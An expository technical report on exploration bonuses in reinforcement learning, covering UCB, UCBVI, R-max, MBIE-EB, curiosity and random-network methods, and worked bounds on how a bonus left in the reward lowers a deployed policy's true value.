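# Exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning and how they distort the deployed policy

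## What an exploration bonus is and why learners use one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. It improves from the data that its own actions produce rather than from a set of correct answers. An exploration bonus is an extra reward that the designer gives during training whenever the learner tries something whose outcome is still uncertain or reaches a situation it has rarely or never met.

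The learner receives the bonus only during training. Its behaviour after deployment may still reflect the bonus, because the learner chose that behaviour while the bonus counted towards its reward.

### States, actions, rewards and values

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (in a maze, the squares on which the learner can stand), a set of actions (up, down, left, right), and transition probabilities, which give the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state. It also has a reward function r(s,a), which assigns a number to taking action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there. Throughout this report, r stands for the true reward, the one the designer wants maximised. It is also often called the task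 reward or extrinsic reward.

A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state, or gives a probability for each action. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and the horizon H is the number of steps in it. The true value J(π) is the total true reward that a learner following π can expect in an episode. For tasks without an end, *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual variant, which multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

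Two further quantities do most of the work in the algorithms. Q(s,a) is the total reward that the learner can expect from state s onward if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards, and V(s) is the largest Q(s,a) over the available actions. They obey a simple recursion:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + expected V(next state)

Planning, or dynamic programming, computes Q from known transition probabilities and rewards, starting at the last step, where nothing follows, and working backwards to the first. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state. A reward at step 15 raises the value of every earlier state from which a good policy can reach it, and a bonus added to the reward has the same effect.

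A learner that starts without the transition probabilities and rewards must estimate them, and it gets data only about the actions it takes.

### Why random trial fails

The difficulty already appears in a multi-armed bandit, a problem with one state and one step per episode, named after the slot machine. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives an example with two options. Option 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Option 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. A learner tries each option once and then always takes the one with the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, its single trial of option 2 gives 0, so it estimates the option's value as 0 and never tries it again to correct the estimate. It then loses an average of 1/4 per round, or 250 over a thousand rounds. The sum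 of these shortfalls over all rounds of learning is called the regret.

An obvious fix is to act at random some of the time. The ε-greedy rule takes the best-looking option with probability 1 − ε and a uniformly random one otherwise. This works in a bandit, but it wastes rounds on options that the data ruled out long ago. With A options and T rounds, Foster and Rakhlin's bound on its regret grows as A^(1/3) · T^(2/3), while the more selective rule described below achieves √(AT), both up to constants and logarithms. For ten options and a million rounds, these expressions are roughly 21,500 and 3,200.

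Random action can fail altogether when episodes have many steps. Suppose a chain has 20 steps with two actions at each, where one action leads onward, the other ends the episode, and the only reward is at the far end. A learner that acts uniformly at random reaches the reward with probability (1/2)^20, or one in 1,048,576. The ε-greedy rule does no better at first, because every estimate is zero and so neither action looks better than the other. Foster and Rakhlin call this construction a combination lock and note that the number of episodes needed grows as 2^H, where H is the number of steps, so ten more steps multiply it by about a thousand.

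The learner fails even though the task requires it to learn little. The chain has only 20 wrong actions, and each failed episode reveals one of them. A learner that recorded these actions and never repeated one would reach the end by its 21st episode at the latest.

Following Thrun's 1992 distinction, Amin and colleagues call exploration "undirected" when it relies on randomness alone and "directed" when it uses the learner's record of its experience, such as how often it has tried each action. Exploration bonuses are the main directed method that also takes the true reward into account. The chain is a worst case, designed so that no intermediate reward indicates the right path. Foster and Rakhlin themselves write that it remains unclear how much deliberate exploration matters in practice, and in which domains, particularly now that many systems start from a powerful pre-trained model.

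### Optimism and the upper-confidence-bound rule

Most bonuses with proven guarantees follow a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner estimates the highest value each option could plausibly have given its data, then acts as if those estimates were correct. With high probability, the estimates are at least as high as the true optimal values.

For a bandit this gives the upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let n be the number of times the learner has tried an option. In Foster and Rakhlin's version, the learner picks the option with the largest value of

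average reward so far + √( 2 ln(2T²A/δ) / n )

The second term is the bonus. Its size comes from a standard inequality about averages, which guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every option's true mean stays within one bonus of its observed average in all rounds at once. The bonus shrinks as n grows, because the true mean of an option the learner has tried often is less likely to be far above its observed average.

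Here is one round in numbers. Take two options, a thousand rounds and δ = 0.05, which makes the bonus about 6.03/√n. After 544 rounds the record might look like this:

| | Times tried | Average reward | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 400 | 0.600 | 0.302 | 0.902 |
| Option 2 | 144 | 0.400 | 0.503 | 0.903 |

A greedy learner would choose option 1. UCB narrowly favors option 2 because it has been tried only 144 times, compared with 400 for option 1, so its estimate is less certain. If option 2 now gives a reward of 0, its average drops to 0.397, its bonus to 0.501 and its sum to 0.898, and the learner chooses option 1 next. If the reward is 1 instead, the sum rises to 0.905 and the learner chooses option 2 again.

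A short argument shows why the rule works, and more technical versions of it appear in nearly every analysis of exploration bonuses. If the confidence intervals hold, the best option's true mean is no higher than its own upper bound, which is no higher than the upper bound of the option the learner picked, since the learner picked the largest. So the learner's shortfall in that round is at most the gap between the upper and lower bounds of its chosen option, which is twice the bonus. A large shortfall can therefore occur only when the learner is very uncertain about its choice, and making that choice reduces the uncertainty, so large shortfalls cannot go on for long. Adding up the bonuses over all rounds gives the √(AT) growth quoted above, and no algorithm can improve on that in the worst case by more than a logarithmic factor.

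The guarantee is conservative. In the worked round, twice the bonus for option 2 is just over 1, which adds no information because rewards are already known to lie between 0 and 1. A bonus large enough for a proof is often larger than is desirable in practice. Choosing the right size, especially with many states, is a separate topic.

### A bonus in the reward and a bonus at the choice of action

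With more than one state, the designer has to decide where the bonus enters the calculation.

One option is to add the bonus only when choosing an action. The learner estimates Q(s,a) from the true reward alone, and in state s it picks the action with the largest sum of Q(s,a) and a confidence term based on N(s,a), the number of times it has taken action a in state s. The textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* describes UCB in this form and warns that samples in reinforcement learning are rarely independent, so the constant that suits a bandit is no longer justified.

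The other option is to add the exploration bonus b, often called the intrinsic reward, to the reward r. The learner then trains on the augmented reward r + b, so its value estimates include both. A coefficient called the bonus weight usually sets how much b counts relative to r.

The 20-step chain shows why it matters where the bonus is applied. Suppose it affects only the choice of action. Until the learner first reaches the end, every Q is zero, so the confidence term alone decides, and it favours whichever action the learner has taken less often in that state. The count at the first state holds no information about what remains untried at the fifteenth. The learner therefore takes each action about half the time. Half its visits to the first state lead to the second, half of those lead to the third, and so on, so the expected wait to reach the far end is again on the order of a million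 episodes.

If the reward now includes a bonus of 1 for an untried action, and the learner has reached step 15 but has never tried one of the two actions there, the recursion gives that action a value of 1. The state at step 15 is then worth 1, as is the onward action at step 14, and so on back to the start. The learner therefore already prefers to move onward in the first state, fourteen steps before it can collect the bonus. A discount factor of 0.95 would reduce the value of moving onward from the start to about 0.49, which is still more than the zero it would get for ending the episode.

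Foster and Rakhlin apply optimism to problems with many states by using bonuses computed from past data to construct value functions that lie above the optimal ones at every state and step. The resulting regret bounds grow polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon, whereas acting at random needs exponentially many episodes.

A learner that trains on r + b, the reward plus the bonus, ends up with value estimates that no longer measure the true reward. A learner that adds the bonus only when choosing actions can drop it at the end of training, because its value estimates never included it.

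### Sutton's bonus, and the gap between training and use

The reward bonus dates back at least to 1990 and Richard Sutton's work on Dyna, a family of learners that build a model of their surroundings and plan with it between real steps. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, presented a version called Dyna-Q and argued that it adapts easily to a changing environment. His companion paper, *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, defines the bonus. For each state and action, the learner records the number of time steps n since it last tried that action there, and every update of Q uses r + c√n in place of the reward r, where c is the bonus weight. Planning then carries the bonus back to earlier states. The learner also plans with actions it has never tried,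 so their bonuses can spread in the same way.

Unlike the UCB bonus, Sutton's bonus grows the longer an action goes unused. He wanted the learner to detect when its environment had changed, and old observations are weak evidence of what a changing environment is like now.

He tested the idea in small mazes, with ten planning updates for every real step. In one experiment, only a long path to the goal was open for the first 3,000 steps. Then a shortcut opened, and the long path stayed open too. Only the learner with the bonus found the shortcut. The same learner without the bonus kept using the long path because it still worked. In a second experiment, which blocked the old path after 1,000 steps, both of these learners found the new route because failing on the familiar one was enough to make them search.

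Sutton also reported that, before the shortcut opened, the learner with the bonus collected reward at a slightly lower rate than the one without, because it kept leaving a good path to recheck areas it had already explored. He wrote that in an environment that never changes, the learner with the bonus "will eventually perform worse". He measured learners still in training with the bonus running, so his results show how continued exploration reduces reward but do not isolate the effect of freezing the policy and switching the bonus off.

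That second case is the one that matters to whoever uses the policy. Regret counts the reward lost on every detour the learner makes during training, but what the learner finds out on a detour can help it get more reward later. A deployed policy, one put to use after training, no longer learns, so it gains nothing from any detours it still makes.

Let B(π) be the expected total bonus that policy π collects in an episode. Training on the augmented reward optimises for the largest J(π) + B(π), and the resulting policy may not have the largest true value J(π), which is what matters in deployment. Suppose one route through a maze has a true value of 1.0 and collects a bonus of 0.1, while another has a true value of 0.8 and collects 0.4. The second route has the higher training total, 1.2 compared with 1.1, so training leads to that route. Once the bonus is removed, the policy earns 0.8, when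 the first route would have earned 1.0.

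## Choosing the bonus and its size

A larger bonus can pull the policy further from maximizing the true reward, so designers want the smallest bonus that still makes the learner explore. In small problems, where the learner can count its visits to every state and action, designers can use statistics to calculate a usable size. In larger problems, they need a substitute for the counts and set the size mostly by experiment.

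### Upper confidence bound value iteration

The standard method for small problems is upper confidence bound value iteration, or UCBVI. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it for tasks with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the learner knows the reward function but not the transition probabilities. One episode goes as follows:

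1. The learner estimates the transitions from its counts. If it has taken action a in state s N(s,a) times and landed in state y on N(s,a,y) of them, its estimate P̂(y|s,a) is N(s,a,y)/N(s,a).
2. It plans backwards from the last step. The value after the end, V at step H+1, is zero. At each earlier step h it computes, for every action it has tried, Q_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P̂(y|s,a) V_{h+1}(y) + b(s,a), where the sum runs over the next states y and b is the bonus.
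3. It caps the result. No policy can collect more than H in an episode, so it lowers any larger value to H. It also keeps the value from the previous episode if that was lower. An action it has never tried in a state gets the value H.
4. It sets V_h(s) to the largest Q_h(s,a) and moves on to step h−1.
5. It plays the episode, taking the action with the highest Q_h at each step, and adds what it saw to the counts.

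In the simpler of the paper's two versions, the bonus is 7HL/√N(s,a), where L = ln(5SAT/δ), T is the total number of steps in the run, and δ is the probability of failure the designer will accept.

### Why the values are optimistic

The bonus has one job in the proof, which is to cover the learner's estimation error. Let P be the true transition probabilities, and let V* and Q* be the true optimal values. Suppose that for every state, action and step

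Σ P(y|s,a) V*_{h+1}(y) − Σ P̂(y|s,a) V*_{h+1}(y) ≤ b(s,a)

so the estimated transitions never understate the value of what comes next by more than the bonus. Then V_h(s) is at least V*_h(s) in every state and at every step.

The proof runs backwards, like the planning. After the last step both values are zero, so the claim holds there. Now assume that it holds at step h+1. Then, leaving out the arguments (s,a) and y,

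r + Σ P̂ V_{h+1} + b ≥ r + Σ P̂ V*_{h+1} + b ≥ r + Σ P V*_{h+1} = Q*_h

The first inequality uses the assumption about step h+1, since raising the values of the next states can only raise their average. The second is the condition on the bonus. Capping the estimate at H and at the previous episode's value preserves the bound because both are at least Q*_h, the latter by the same argument applied to that episode. Taking the maximum over actions gives V_h ≥ V*_h, which is the assumption needed for step h−1.

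It remains to find a bonus that satisfies the condition. The sum Σ P̂ V* is just the average of V* over the N next states that the learner has observed, and each of those values lies between 0 and H. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability that such an average falls short of its mean by more than t to exp(−2Nt²/H²). The condition has to hold for S·A·H combinations of state, action and step, and for up to T values of N. Giving each case an equal share of δ and solving for t yields

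b = H √( ln(SAHT/δ) / (2N) )

This is where the 1/√N comes from. The logarithm is the price of demanding that the bound hold everywhere at once.

Azar and colleagues stress that the argument applies the inequality to V*, a fixed function, and not to the learner's own V, which depends on the same data as P̂. Earlier analyses bounded the error in the whole list of S transition probabilities, which added an extra factor of √S.

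The published bonus is much larger than it needs to be on RiverSwim, a common test in which a swimmer must keep going against a current to reach the large reward. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) uses a version with 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps per episode. For 100,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the formula just derived gives a bonus of about 33/√N, while the published 7HL/√N is about 1,451/√N. The derived bonus drops below the cap of 10 after 11 visits, but the published one takes about 21,000. Until then, the published bonus gives every action at the start of an episode the same value of 10, whatever the learner has found out about it.

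### Tighter constants and the variance bonus

Drago and colleagues tightened the original proof. Their simple bonus is 2HL/√N, where L = ln(5HSAT/δ) is slightly larger than the original logarithm. In the RiverSwim example, the bonus is about 461/√N, which falls below the cap after about 2,100 visits.

The second version of UCBVI gains more. Its starting point is that errors in the transition probabilities hardly matter if all the likely next states are worth about the same. The bonus therefore depends on the variance of the next state's value, where the simple version assumes the worst possible spread. With the refined constants it is

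b = √( 4L·Var / N ) + 7HL / (3(N−1)) + √( 4C / N )

for N of at least 2. Var is the variance of V_{h+1} over next states under the estimated transitions. C is a correction that starts at H² and shrinks once the learner has visited the next states often enough.

The correction is needed because the induction no longer works without it. Suppose two possible next states have true values 0 and 1, but the learner still estimates both at 10. These estimates are optimistic, but their variance is zero, so the first term vanishes even though the variance of the true values is not zero. Azar and colleagues showed that the optimistic values are close enough to the true ones for the correction to make up the difference.

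That term shrinks extremely slowly. In the RiverSwim example, C would start to fall only after nearly two billion visits to a next state, so it stays at H² for the whole run. Even so, the variance bonus is far smaller than the refined simple bonus. For an action with 1,000 visits whose next-state values have a standard deviation of 1, the variance bonus is about 1.5, while the refined simple bonus is 14.6, still above the cap.

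Experiments by Drago and colleagues are consistent with this arithmetic. On random problems with 3 states and 3 actions, both forms of the variance bonus did much better than the simple one, whose regret began to level off only in runs of a million episodes. On RiverSwim, the tighter variance bonus cut regret by a factor of about 1.9 compared with the original, although the two differ only in their constants. A newer algorithm, MVP, has a better guarantee for short runs but much larger constants, and its regret on RiverSwim showed no sign of levelling off. These are tiny problems and the RiverSwim figures come from four runs, but constants that theorists usually ignore clearly matter to anyone who runs the algorithm. According to the paper's summary, the new analysis gives a tenfold smaller regret bound for the simple bonus, but the leading constants in the two printed theorems are 20 and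 about 27. Restoring a factor that the original proof seems to have dropped gives a twofold improvement.

### Other ways to turn a count into a bonus

UCBVI descends from methods that turn the count into optimism in other ways. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) uses an all-or-nothing rule. The learner plans with a model in which every action that has not been tried enough gives the largest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state that keeps giving it. Once the learner has tried an action a set number of times, it replaces these imaginary values with the observed reward and transition frequencies, which ends the optimism about that action.

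The rule works because the best policy in this partly imaginary model either earns close to the best achievable reward or has a good chance of reaching an action that still needs trying. The second case can happen only a limited number of times before the model is complete. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that, with high probability, the learner gets near-optimal average reward in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof also covers two-player games, in which an opponent influences where the learner goes.

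Their threshold is too large to use in practice. It is at least the cube of 4·S·M·R/ε, where S is the number of states, M is roughly the number of steps a good policy needs to reach its long-run average, R is the largest reward, and ε is the allowed error in average reward. For five states, M = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the learner would have to try each action in each state at least eight billion times. Rao and Whiteson write that even with a threshold set by hand, R-MAX and many similar algorithms perform poorly in practice, because exploration within a state is random until the learner has enough data there.

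Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, made the optimism fade gradually. Their method, MBIE-EB, is for tasks without an end, with discount factor γ, and adds β/√N to each value, where

β = (1/(1−γ)) √( ln(2SAm/δ) / 2 )

and m is the largest number of observations that the learner uses for any one action in a state. Since 1/(1−γ) is the highest total discounted reward possible, it plays the part of H, and the formula is nearly the one derived above for UCBVI. Strehl and Littman proved that the resulting values are optimistic with high probability. They also proved that the learner's policy is within ε of optimal at all but a polynomial number of steps, though the bad steps may come at any time. The literature calls this kind of guarantee PAC-MDP, short for "probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes".

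In the worst case their bound is no better than the one for R-MAX, but they argue that their method is almost certain to do better in practice. In a bandit problem, for example, R-MAX tries every option the full number of times, however bad it looks, while a learner with a gradually shrinking bonus drops an option as soon as its upper bound falls below that of another. In their experiments the method also did better when they set m very high or removed it, although the proof relies on m.

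### A bonus that shrinks too fast

A bonus that decays like 1/N looks attractive if smaller bonuses distort the policy less. In *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, Kolter and Ng (2009) studied the bonus β/(1+n), where n is the visit count plus any imaginary visits that express the designer's prior beliefs. They compared their learner with an ideal Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for every possible set of transitions and maximises its expected reward over the next H steps, including any gain from what it learns along the way. Computing the ideal policy exactly is infeasible except in very simple cases. Kolter and Ng proved that with β = 2H², their learner's expected reward is within ε of the ideal learner's at all but a polynomial number of steps. Their bound on the number of exceptions is smaller than those for earlier PAC-MDP methods.

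A theorem in the same paper covers every bonus bounded by β/n^p with p greater than 1/2. For any such bonus, there is a problem in which the learner, with probability above 0.15, stays worse than the true optimum by at least a fixed amount for an unlimited number of steps.

The proof uses a bandit with two options. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, but the learner doesn't know this probability. The second gives a fixed reward slightly below 3/4 and earns no bonus because its reward is already known. After n trials of the first option, its average reward can by chance fall short of 3/4 by an amount on the order of 1/√n. A bonus that decays faster than this will eventually be too small to make up the shortfall. If the average plus the bonus then drops below the known reward, the learner switches to the second option and, like the greedy learner in the earlier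 bandit, never tries the first again.

Suppose the bonus is 1/n, where n is the number of times the learner has tried the first option, and the alternative is a known payment of 0.705. If the first option has succeeded in 14 of 22 trials, its average of 0.636 and bonus of 0.045 add up to about 0.682, so the learner switches permanently to the known payment. If the first option's true success rate is 0.75, the chance of 14 or fewer successes in 22 trials is about 16%, and the learner loses an average of 0.045 in every round after it switches.

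A loss of that size may be acceptable. Kolter and Ng call the setting "fairly extreme" and note that the theorem implies only a small shortfall. They also tested their bonus on a chain of five states in which the agent's action flips to the opposite one a fifth of the time. With β tuned for both methods, their bonus earned more than MBIE-EB over 5,000 steps, and getting stuck was not a serious problem. The prior needs some care, because a strong and wrong one hurt the learner. Its imaginary visits shrink the bonus while the model is still bad.

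| Method | Bonus after n tries | What its authors proved |
|---|---|---|
| R-MAX | Largest possible reward up to a threshold, then nothing | Near-optimal average reward after polynomially many steps |
| MBIE-EB | β/√n | Near-optimal policy at all but polynomially many steps |
| Kolter and Ng | β/(1+n) | Close to the Bayesian policy at all but polynomially many steps, but possibly never optimal |
| UCBVI, simple bonus | 2HL/√n | Optimistic values throughout, with high probability |
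| UCBVI, variance bonus | √(4L·Var/n) plus two corrections | The same, and regret that grows more slowly with H |

### Problems too large to count

A learner that plays a video game from the screen almost never sees the same image twice. Nearly every visit count is therefore 0 or 1, and a bonus based on counts treats everything as equally new. Most methods for such problems instead use a neural network to compute the bonus from how unfamiliar the situation is.

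Pseudo-counts, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2016, stay closest to the original idea. The learner trains a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each state according to how often it has seen similar ones. Let ρ be the probability of a state before the model trains on it once more, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. With real counts, a state seen N times in n observations would go from N/n to (N+1)/(n+1). Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count

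N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

and the bonus is β/√(N̂ + 0.01). If one more look at a screen raises its probability from 0.0100 to 0.0109, the pseudo-count is about 11. A bigger jump would mean a less familiar screen and a lower count.

A bonus based on pseudo-counts has the same form as one based on true counts, but the proof using Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies. The inequality requires N independent observations of what follows this action in this state, and a pseudo-count of 11 may come from screens that only look alike. The density model may barely distinguish two screens that differ only in whether the player holds a key, even if their values are very different, so the bonus can be small where the learner knows nothing about the value.

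Prediction-error curiosity drops the count altogether. In the intrinsic curiosity module, or ICM, published by Deepak Pathak and colleagues in 2017, one network turns each state s into a list of features φ(s). It learns these by predicting which action led from one state to the next, which encourages it to ignore parts of the screen that the agent cannot affect. A second network predicts the features of the next state s′ from the present features and the action. The bonus is proportional to its squared error:

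b = (η/2) · ‖ φ̂(s′) − φ(s′) ‖²

where φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η a scale factor. The error is large in unfamiliar territory and usually falls with practice. But it measures how surprising the next state is, while the induction needs a bound on the error in its value. It also need not go to zero. If a feature comes out as +1 or −1 at random, the best prediction is 0 and the squared error is 1 on every visit, which is how agents come to fixate on noise.

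Random network distillation, or RND, by Yuri Burda and colleagues, avoids much of that problem by predicting something that involves no chance. The designer creates a network f with random weights and never changes it. A second network f̂ learns to reproduce its output on the states that the agent visits, and the bonus is the remaining error:

b = ‖ f̂(s′) − f(s′) ‖²

Since f always gives the same output for the same state, repeated visits can in principle reduce the error to zero. The speed depends on the architecture and the learning rate. No bound relates this speed to the accuracy of the learner's action-value estimates, so the bonus may vanish while an estimate is still wrong or persist long after it is right.

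Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out another difference between these bonuses and UCBVI. The agent receives a bonus in the reward only after it reaches a state, so the bonus can draw it back to a state that was unfamiliar but gives it no reason to take an action for the first time. UCBVI assigns untried actions the highest possible value, a property Wahab and colleagues call first-visit optimism.

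Their own method, VBE, has it at the start of training. The designer creates k random functions f₁ to f_k of state and action, and the learner trains a predictor f̂ᵢ for each. The bonus is the largest error among them:

b(s,a) = maxᵢ | f̂ᵢ(s,a) − fᵢ(s,a) |

The agent takes the action with the highest q(s,a) + c·b(s,a), where q is an ordinary value estimate and c the bonus weight. The bonus enters only at the choice of action, as the count did in the 20-step chain, where it failed to lead the learner onward. VBE gets around this through the way it trains the predictors. Each one learns from an artificial reward

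rᵢ = fᵢ(s,a) − γ fᵢ(s′,a′)

where a′ is the action that the current policy would take next. Added up along a path with discounting, all the terms cancel except the first, so the value function for this reward is exactly fᵢ. The predictor therefore learns as a value estimate does, partly from its own prediction at the next state. If that prediction is still wrong, the error carries back to the present state and keeps the bonus up.

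Wahab and colleagues prove that, for a large enough c, the sum q + c·b at any given state and action starts out above any chosen level with high probability. For 20 predictors, 64 features in the last layer, a level of 1 and 95% confidence, they calculate a c of about 5.6. The result applies to untrained networks. Training on some states changes the predictions at others, and the proof does not guarantee that the bonus for an action stays high until the agent has tried it. Wahab and colleagues acknowledge that b may not be a valid upper confidence bound. They also know of no theory guaranteeing that the bonus decays to zero while the policy keeps changing, though it always did in their experiments.

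The experimental evidence for VBE is strongest where exploration is the whole task. On the Deepsea grid with all rewards removed, VBE visited every state at every size tested, including all 1,275 states of the grid with side 50. RND never covered a whole grid, and on the side-50 grid it slowed sharply after about 300 states. A variant of VBE that trained the predictors directly on the random functions did better than RND but worse than the full method, probably because its errors shrank too quickly. A single predictor was enough for full coverage, but the theorem gives no guarantee at 95% confidence with fewer than eight, so the initial optimism it describes cannot fully explain the result. On six Atari games, with three runs each, VBE did about as well as RND, and no method did well on the hard game Private Eye.

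### Too small and too large

For count-based bonuses, the effect of choosing the wrong size can be calculated. If the bonus is β/√N, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most exp(−2β²/H²) that it fails to cover the error of a single estimate. This bound is 61% for β = H/2, 14% for β = H and 0.03% for β = 2H. A failure does the most harm when it affects the best action, because the learner may then abandon that action permanently.

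A bonus that is too large wastes time. If an action is worse than the best one by Δ, the learner keeps trying it until its bonus falls below Δ, which takes roughly (β/Δ)² tries once the best action's own bonus is negligible. Doubling β from H to 2H therefore quadruples the wasted tries but makes the bound on the failure probability 400 times smaller. Increasing β is worthwhile at first, but once the failure probability is negligible, further increases multiply the wasted tries for little benefit.

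In the RiverSwim problem of Drago and colleagues, the two actions in the first state differ in value by only about 0.1. The bonus of 33/√N would fall below that difference after about 107,000 tries of the worse action. The refined simple bonus, 461/√N, would take about 21 million tries, but the run lasts only one million steps.

This is why people who use these methods shrink the bonus. In Kolter and Ng's chain, where H was 6, their theorem requires β = 72, but the best value they found was 2.5, and the best for MBIE-EB was also 2.5. According to *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016), papers on PAC-MDP algorithms have rarely reported experiments, and those that did tuned the parameters, after which the guarantee no longer applied. A bonus with a tuned β is therefore a heuristic, though one with a sensible shape. Its rate of decay deserves more trust than its constant, since Kolter and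 Ng found that the difference between 1/n and 1/√n bonuses remained after tuning.

Counting bonuses are in units of reward, so if all rewards become ten times larger, the bonuses must too. Curiosity and RND bonuses are prediction errors, and their units are arbitrary because they depend on the scale of a network's outputs. No formula converts them into reward, so designers try several weights and keep the best. Wahab and colleagues tried weights of 1, 3 and 10 on their small problems and used 10 for every method on every Atari game.

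The bonus's size also affects how much of it is left when training stops. After a million steps of RiverSwim, spread evenly over its ten state-action pairs, the refined simple bonus would still be about 1.5 for each pair, fifteen times the difference in value between the two actions in the first state. Even a modest imbalance in the visit counts could then determine which action the final policy takes in that state.

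## Calculating how much value the bonus can cost

If the bonus is still being added to the reward when training stops, the final policy's true value is below the best policy's by at most the extra bonus it collects. The proof takes two lines if the learner knows the transition probabilities. If it has to estimate them, the bound needs another term for the estimation errors.

### Known transitions

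Let π* be a policy with the highest true value J, and let π̂ be the policy that training produces, the one with the highest J + B. Since no policy beats π̂ on J + B,

J(π̂) + B(π̂) ≥ J(π*) + B(π*)

and rearranging gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ B(π̂) − B(π*)

The left side is the value loss and the right side is the error term. If the bonus is never negative, B(π*) is at least zero, so the loss is also at most B(π̂). This bound is weaker, but the designer can estimate it by running π̂ and adding up the bonuses. B(π*) can't be estimated this way because π* is unknown. The bonus changes throughout training, so B here uses the bonus as it stood when the learner computed π̂.

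In the earlier maze, training chose a route with a true value of 0.8 and a bonus of 0.4 over one with a true value of 1.0 and a bonus of 0.1. The loss is 0.2, the error term is 0.3 and B(π̂) is 0.4. The error term exceeds the loss by 0.1, which is how much higher the chosen route scored in training (1.2 − 1.1). The bound is therefore exact when the two policies have equal training scores.

Bonuses can cause a loss only when policies collect different amounts. Suppose every action earns a bonus of 0.1 and every episode lasts 20 steps. Every policy then collects 2, so their ranking doesn't change and the loss is zero. The weaker bound, B(π̂) = 2, still allows a loss of up to 2. Bonuses also cancel wherever two policies behave alike. If they share the first 15 steps of a route, only the bonuses on the last five can affect the choice between them.

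A constant bonus is harmless only if all episodes have the same length. If an episode ends when the learner reaches the goal, the bonus rewards it for staying away. With a bonus of 0.1 per step, a policy that reaches a goal worth 1 in five steps collects 1.5, while one that wanders for 20 steps without reaching the goal collects 2. Training therefore favors the second policy, although its true value is zero.

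With a bonus weight c, training maximises J + cB, and the error term becomes c times the difference in bonus. Raising c can never improve the true value of the exact maximiser. Let π₁ be the best policy at a low weight and π₂ the best at a higher one. Each policy's total at its own weight is at least as high as the other's, and adding these two inequalities shows that π₂ collects at least as much bonus as π₁. Since π₁ has at least as high a total at the low weight without collecting more bonus, its true value must be at least as high as that of π₂.

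In practice, training rarely finds the exact maximiser. Let u be the amount by which π̂ falls short of the highest possible J + B. The same two lines then give

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ B(π̂) − B(π*) + u

Too few updates, a local optimum or a network that cannot represent the best policy can all make u large. The designer usually doesn't know u, because calculating it requires knowing the best achievable training total. The loss can therefore be large even when B(π̂) is small. For example, a robot that stands still in a familiar corner collects almost no bonus and may earn no reward either.

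### A worked example with two actions

Suppose a learner chooses between two actions in a one-step problem. Action A gives a reward of 1.0, and the learner has tried it 10,000 times. Action B gives a reward of 0.9, and the learner has tried it 100 times. Both reward estimates are already correct, and the bonus is 2/√N, where N is the number of times the learner has tried the action. A's bonus is 0.02 and B's is 0.20, so the totals are 1.02 and 1.10 and the learner chooses B. It loses 0.10 in reward, and the error term, which is the difference between the bonuses, is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18.

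The table shows what happens as the learner keeps trying B, with A's count held fixed at 10,000.

| Visits to B | Total for A | Total for B | Choice | Value loss | Error term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.020 | 1.100 | B | 0.1 | 0.180 |
| 200 | 1.020 | 1.041 | B | 0.1 | 0.121 |
| 277 | 1.0200 | 1.0202 | B | 0.1 | 0.1002 |
| 278 | 1.02000 | 1.01995 | A | 0 | 0 |

The learner stops choosing B when B's bonus, 2/√N, falls below 0.12, at about 278 visits. By then, it has chosen B another 178 times and lost 17.8 in reward. If the designer stops training and freezes the policy before then, the policy loses 0.1 in reward every time someone uses it, with no limit on the total.

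In a real run, A's count would rise too, so A's bonus would keep shrinking and the learner would occasionally choose B again, for example after about 50 more tries of A. The learner stops choosing B permanently once B has had 400 visits, because B's bonus is then no more than the 0.1 difference in reward. The total loss from the starting point is therefore at most 30. The risk of freezing the wrong policy also drops quickly. While A's count grows from 10,000 to 40,000, the learner chooses B only about 53 times, so stopping at a random round in that stretch would freeze the policy on B less than 0.2% of the time.

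The loss falls to zero in a single jump because there are only two policies to choose from, and one is worse by 0.1. *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs* (Tirinzoni, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2021) uses the same fact in larger problems. With finitely many states, actions and steps, there are finitely many deterministic policies, so each one is either optimal or worse by at least a fixed positive amount, called the minimum policy gap. If the bound on the loss drops below that gap, the loss must be zero.

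The minimum policy gap can be much larger than the differences between individual actions. Tirinzoni and colleagues illustrate this with a binary tree in which going right at the root can lead to a large reward and going left only to a tiny one. Choosing correctly among the actions on the left may require very precise estimates. But a learner that always goes right doesn't need to make that choice, because a mistake in a state that a policy never reaches doesn't lower that policy's value.

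If the bonuses never decay from 0.02 for A and 0.20 for B, the totals remain 1.02 and 1.10, and the learner always chooses B. Prediction-error curiosity can behave this way if B's outcome is random. Over the next 10,000 rounds the learner loses 1,000 in reward, compared with at most 30 when the bonus decays. The error term is still 0.18 at the end.

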